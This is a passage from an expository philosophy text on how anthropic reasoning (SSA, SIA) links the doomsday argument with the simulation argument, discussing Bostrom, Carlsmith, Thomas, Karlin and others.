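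| Future | Observers | Observers who seem to have your birth rank | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 66.6% | 0.1% |
| Long future without simulations | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Long future with simulations | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,001 | 33.3% | 99.8% |

Under SSA, the doomsday argument still makes an early end a thousand times as likely as a long future without simulations, but only twice as likely as a long future with them, because so many people there have a low apparent rank. Even in that long future, someone who seems to live early is probably in a simulation, since 1,000 of the 1,001 people with her apparent rank are. Under SIA, she should be almost certain that she lives in a simulation.

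Aranyosi (2004), in *The Doomsday Simulation Argument*, also combines the two arguments but concludes, much more optimistically, that humanity will almost certainly reach a posthuman stage and that we almost certainly don't live in a simulation. If he is right, only Bostrom's second alternative is left, which is that posthuman civilisations hardly ever run ancestor simulations.

The table doesn't support this conclusion. The probability that humanity has a long future and that you are one of its original members is about 0.1% under SSA and 0.2% under SIA. It rises to about 33% under SSA if the reference class excludes everybody who knows that they live after the transition, but that is still far from certain. To be as confident as Aranyosi, one needs another reason to think simulations are rare, and it must not also make extinction more likely. Optimism would then depend on that reason rather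 than on the combination of the two arguments.

Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, grants that the two arguments are similar in structure, but argues that their differences are important enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the doomsday argument to fail.

One difference supports him. Bostrom's principle of indifference only divides your confidence among people within one world, when you can't tell which of them you are. Unlike the doomsday argument, it doesn't change how likely any world is. Someone who rejects inferences from birth rank can still accept this principle, just as supporters of SSA and SIA agree about the prisoners in the hundred cells.

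The arguments are harder to separate when we ask how likely a world full of simulations is in the first place. Anyone who uses SIA to reject the doomsday argument must also accept the 99.8% in the last row. Carlsmith notes that SSA can count heavily against the same world. Most of an advanced civilisation's resources would probably go to its own citizens, who would know they lived in one. If the third future also had 10²⁰ such citizens and they belonged to our reference class, SSA would favour an early end over it by about 500,000 to one.

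Contrary to Lewis, *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments* holds that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusions. That is right for people who accept SSA and include those citizens in the reference class, but it gives people who reject SSA no reason to doubt Bostrom's conclusions.

Simulations also weaken Grace's argument for a great filter ahead of us, as *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues. If the one civilisation that spreads in the earlier example runs a billion simulations of civilisations like ours, the number that seem to be at our stage rises from 100 to 1,000,000,100 with an early filter, and from a million to 1,001,000,000 with a late one. SIA then favours a late filter by only 1.001 to one, instead of 10,000 to one.

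### Carlsmith's stronger version

Bostrom's argument uses estimates of how much computing power an advanced civilisation would have. Carlsmith discusses two objections to relying on these estimates. The first is that our evidence about the limits of computers comes from the same sciences as our evidence that the stars are real. Bostrom assumes that simulators would save computing power by leaving out most of the universe, including the details of distant stars. If the stars are real, we probably don't live in a simulation of this kind, and it seems arbitrary to trust science about computers but not about stars.

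The second objection is that people in a simulation have never observed the world outside it, and the physics they study may be nothing like the physics of that world. So the more confident we become that we live in a simulation, the less reason we have to trust the estimates that led us to think so.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's defenders may be able to answer both objections, but he prefers an argument that doesn't need the estimates. That argument supports a narrower claim, that we can't reasonably be confident both that most people with experiences like ours live in simulations and that we don't.

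He illustrates it with ten people in identical white rooms, nine of them simulated. God has drawn the numbers 1 to 10 from a hat and written a different one on each person's hand. You are one of the ten, you know all this, and the number on your hand is 3. Before you looked, you should have been 90% confident that you were simulated. Seeing the 3 doesn't change this, because it was equally likely whether or not you were simulated. Carlsmith thinks most details of our lives are like that number. The particular books on your shelves, for example, are no more likely to appear in an original life than in a simulated one.

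The constraint becomes severe when simulated people greatly outnumber originals. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that 999,999 simulated people like you exist for every original. The probability that you live in such a world and are an original can then be at most 0.2 × one in a million, or one in five million.

In another of Carlsmith's cases, you are a scientist about to press a red button. If you are an original, pressing it will create a billion simulated people with exactly your experiences. If you are already in a simulation, it will do nothing. Carlsmith would find it hard to press the button while feeling sure that he was the original. He also doesn't think he could regain that confidence by learning that the copying is slightly imperfect, so that the simulated people see different random specks of light.

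Carlsmith is less sure how far this reasoning extends. Suppose your government announces that it will simulate only squid people. He suspects that you can't rule out being simulated, even though you can see that you are not a squid, because in some possible worlds another species simulates humans whose own government announces plans to simulate squid people, and you could be one of those humans. He admits that this is counterintuitive.

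### What happens to the evidence we began with

Carlsmith imagines a person who is sure that she is not simulated, trusts the estimates of computing power, and gives a 20% probability to most people like her being simulated. If she accepts his constraint, she has to change some of her beliefs. The first row below shows her beliefs before she considers the argument, and the others show four ways to revise them. Values of 0% and 100% are approximate.

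| Approach | She lives in a simulation | Computing estimates are right | The stars she sees are real | Most people like her are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 0% | 99% | 100% | 20% |
| Keep her view of how common simulations are | 20% | 99% | 80% | 20% |
| Decide that simulations must be rare | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Also doubt the computing estimates | 36% | 80% | 64% | 16% |
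| Keep her forecasts for an unsimulated world | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Carlsmith doesn't know which revision is best. If someone decides that simulations must be rare, that looks like dogmatism, because her only new reason would be that she doesn't want to think she is in one. She would be like the scientist who concludes that the red button must be broken. In the row where she also doubts the estimates, more than half of the 36% goes to simulations run in worlds where those estimates are wrong, which fits the idea that people in simulations know little about the world outside.

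The last row comes from an argument by Thomas. Suppose you are sure that, if you are not simulated, there is a 99% chance that nobody will ever simulate people like you and a 1% chance that there will be a billion simulated people for every original. By the principle of indifference, you are a billion times as likely to be a simulated person in the world with simulations as an original there. Since an original has only a 1% chance of being in that world, you are ten million times as likely to be simulated as to be an original in either world. So even a small chance that our descendants will run many simulations seems to make it almost certain that we live in one.

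Carlsmith replies by imagining the strongest possible evidence against simulations, in which computers can't run them, everybody considers them wicked, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Forecasters still give a one in a billion chance that this evidence is misleading and people will run a billion billion simulations of our time. By Thomas's reasoning, we would almost certainly be in a simulation. Carlsmith avoids this result by rejecting the forecasters' figure, because they assumed that they were not simulated, and anyone who accepts the constraint already knows that some of their probabilities must change. We can lower the probability that we are originals in a world with many simulations without lowering the probability that we are originals in a world with none by the same proportion.

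Thomas argues that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, need not raise the odds that we are in one. For example, simulators might save computing power by shutting down each simulation before the people in it could run their own. In that case, a civilisation that survived a singularity and ran many ancestor simulations would have evidence that it was the original.

### From simulation to survival

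Karlin uses the possibility of simulations to support his view that we probably live in a world that survives. Only worlds that survive can remember or simulate their past, so most experiences of a time like ours might belong to the history of such worlds.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and 100 survive, and that each survivor runs 1,000 simulations of its own early history. There are then 1,000 original histories and 100,000 simulated ones. Of these 101,000 histories, 100,100 are either the original history of a survivor or a simulation of it. If you are equally likely to be in any of the 101,000, you have about a 99% chance of being in one of those 100,100.

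This doesn't mean your own chance of surviving is 99%. If you are in one of the original histories, it is still 10%. If you are in a simulation, the survivors are the people or machines outside, who may stop the computer before your world reaches its singularity. The survivors might be machines that killed their biological founders and later simulated them to study them. In that case, simulated people who followed Karlin's reasoning could correctly conclude that something had survived, but not that biological people had.

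The 99% also depends on survivors simulating their own past. A civilisation that wanted to understand extinction might simulate many worlds that die.

It is also unclear whether our existence is evidence that civilisations survive at all. Under SIA, finding ourselves at this stage favours the mix above over a world where all 1,000 civilisations die and nobody runs simulations. It does so by 101 to one, because the mix has 101,000 histories like ours instead of 1,000. Under SSSA, finding ourselves at this stage favours neither if the reference class contains only moments like ours, but favours the world where everybody dies if the class also includes the survivors' own later moments.

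### Would anyone run them?

The computing power required is a weak objection to simulating brains alone. Even if each estimate of the operations needed were a million times too low, a planet-sized computer could simulate all of human history in only ten seconds. Simulating the brains' surroundings is harder. Bostrom agrees that nobody could simulate the whole universe in quantum detail with the physics we know. In his account, simulators would generate only what people observe, and could edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake. The difficulty therefore rules out faithful copies of our universe but still allows simplified ones, in which much of what scientists believe would be false.

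Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, defends Bostrom's second alternative, that posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their evolutionary history. One possible reason is that machines might be able to answer historical questions without recreating whole lives, and another is that recreating history would mean recreating its wars and famines. But nearly all posthuman civilisations would have to refrain, because if most civilisations mature and even one in a thousand of those runs a million simulations, simulated people would be a large majority.

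But if the same reasons apply to every advanced mind, nearly all of them might refrain from running simulations. Someone could be 99% sure of this and assign the remaining 1% to a world full of simulations. If she leaves that 1% unchanged, her probability of living in a simulation is also about 1%, however many simulations that world contains. Under SIA, a million simulations would raise that 1% to over 99.9%.

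The fraction of simulated people also depends on what counts as one observer. Schneider and Olum consider ten groups of 100 identical simulations, where each group has bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. If identical simulations count as one observer, there are ten observers, and each has a one in ten chance of having won. But suppose that after the race the program makes a different tiny change to each of the 100 winning simulations. There would then be 100 winners and nine losers, so before seeing the result, everyone should be 92% confident of having won. To avoid this, Schneider and Olum count every duplicate separately. This leads to the difficulty they raised about computers that do every calculation twice, since N would depend on how engineers protect their machines against errors.

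Finally, simulated people may have no experiences. You know that you have experiences, so if digital minds can't be conscious, you are not in an ancestor simulation that runs on a computer. Simulated people would then not be observers, so they would not belong in Bostrom's fraction. Human-like experience on Earth would end with the last biological person, however many simulations of human history machines ran.
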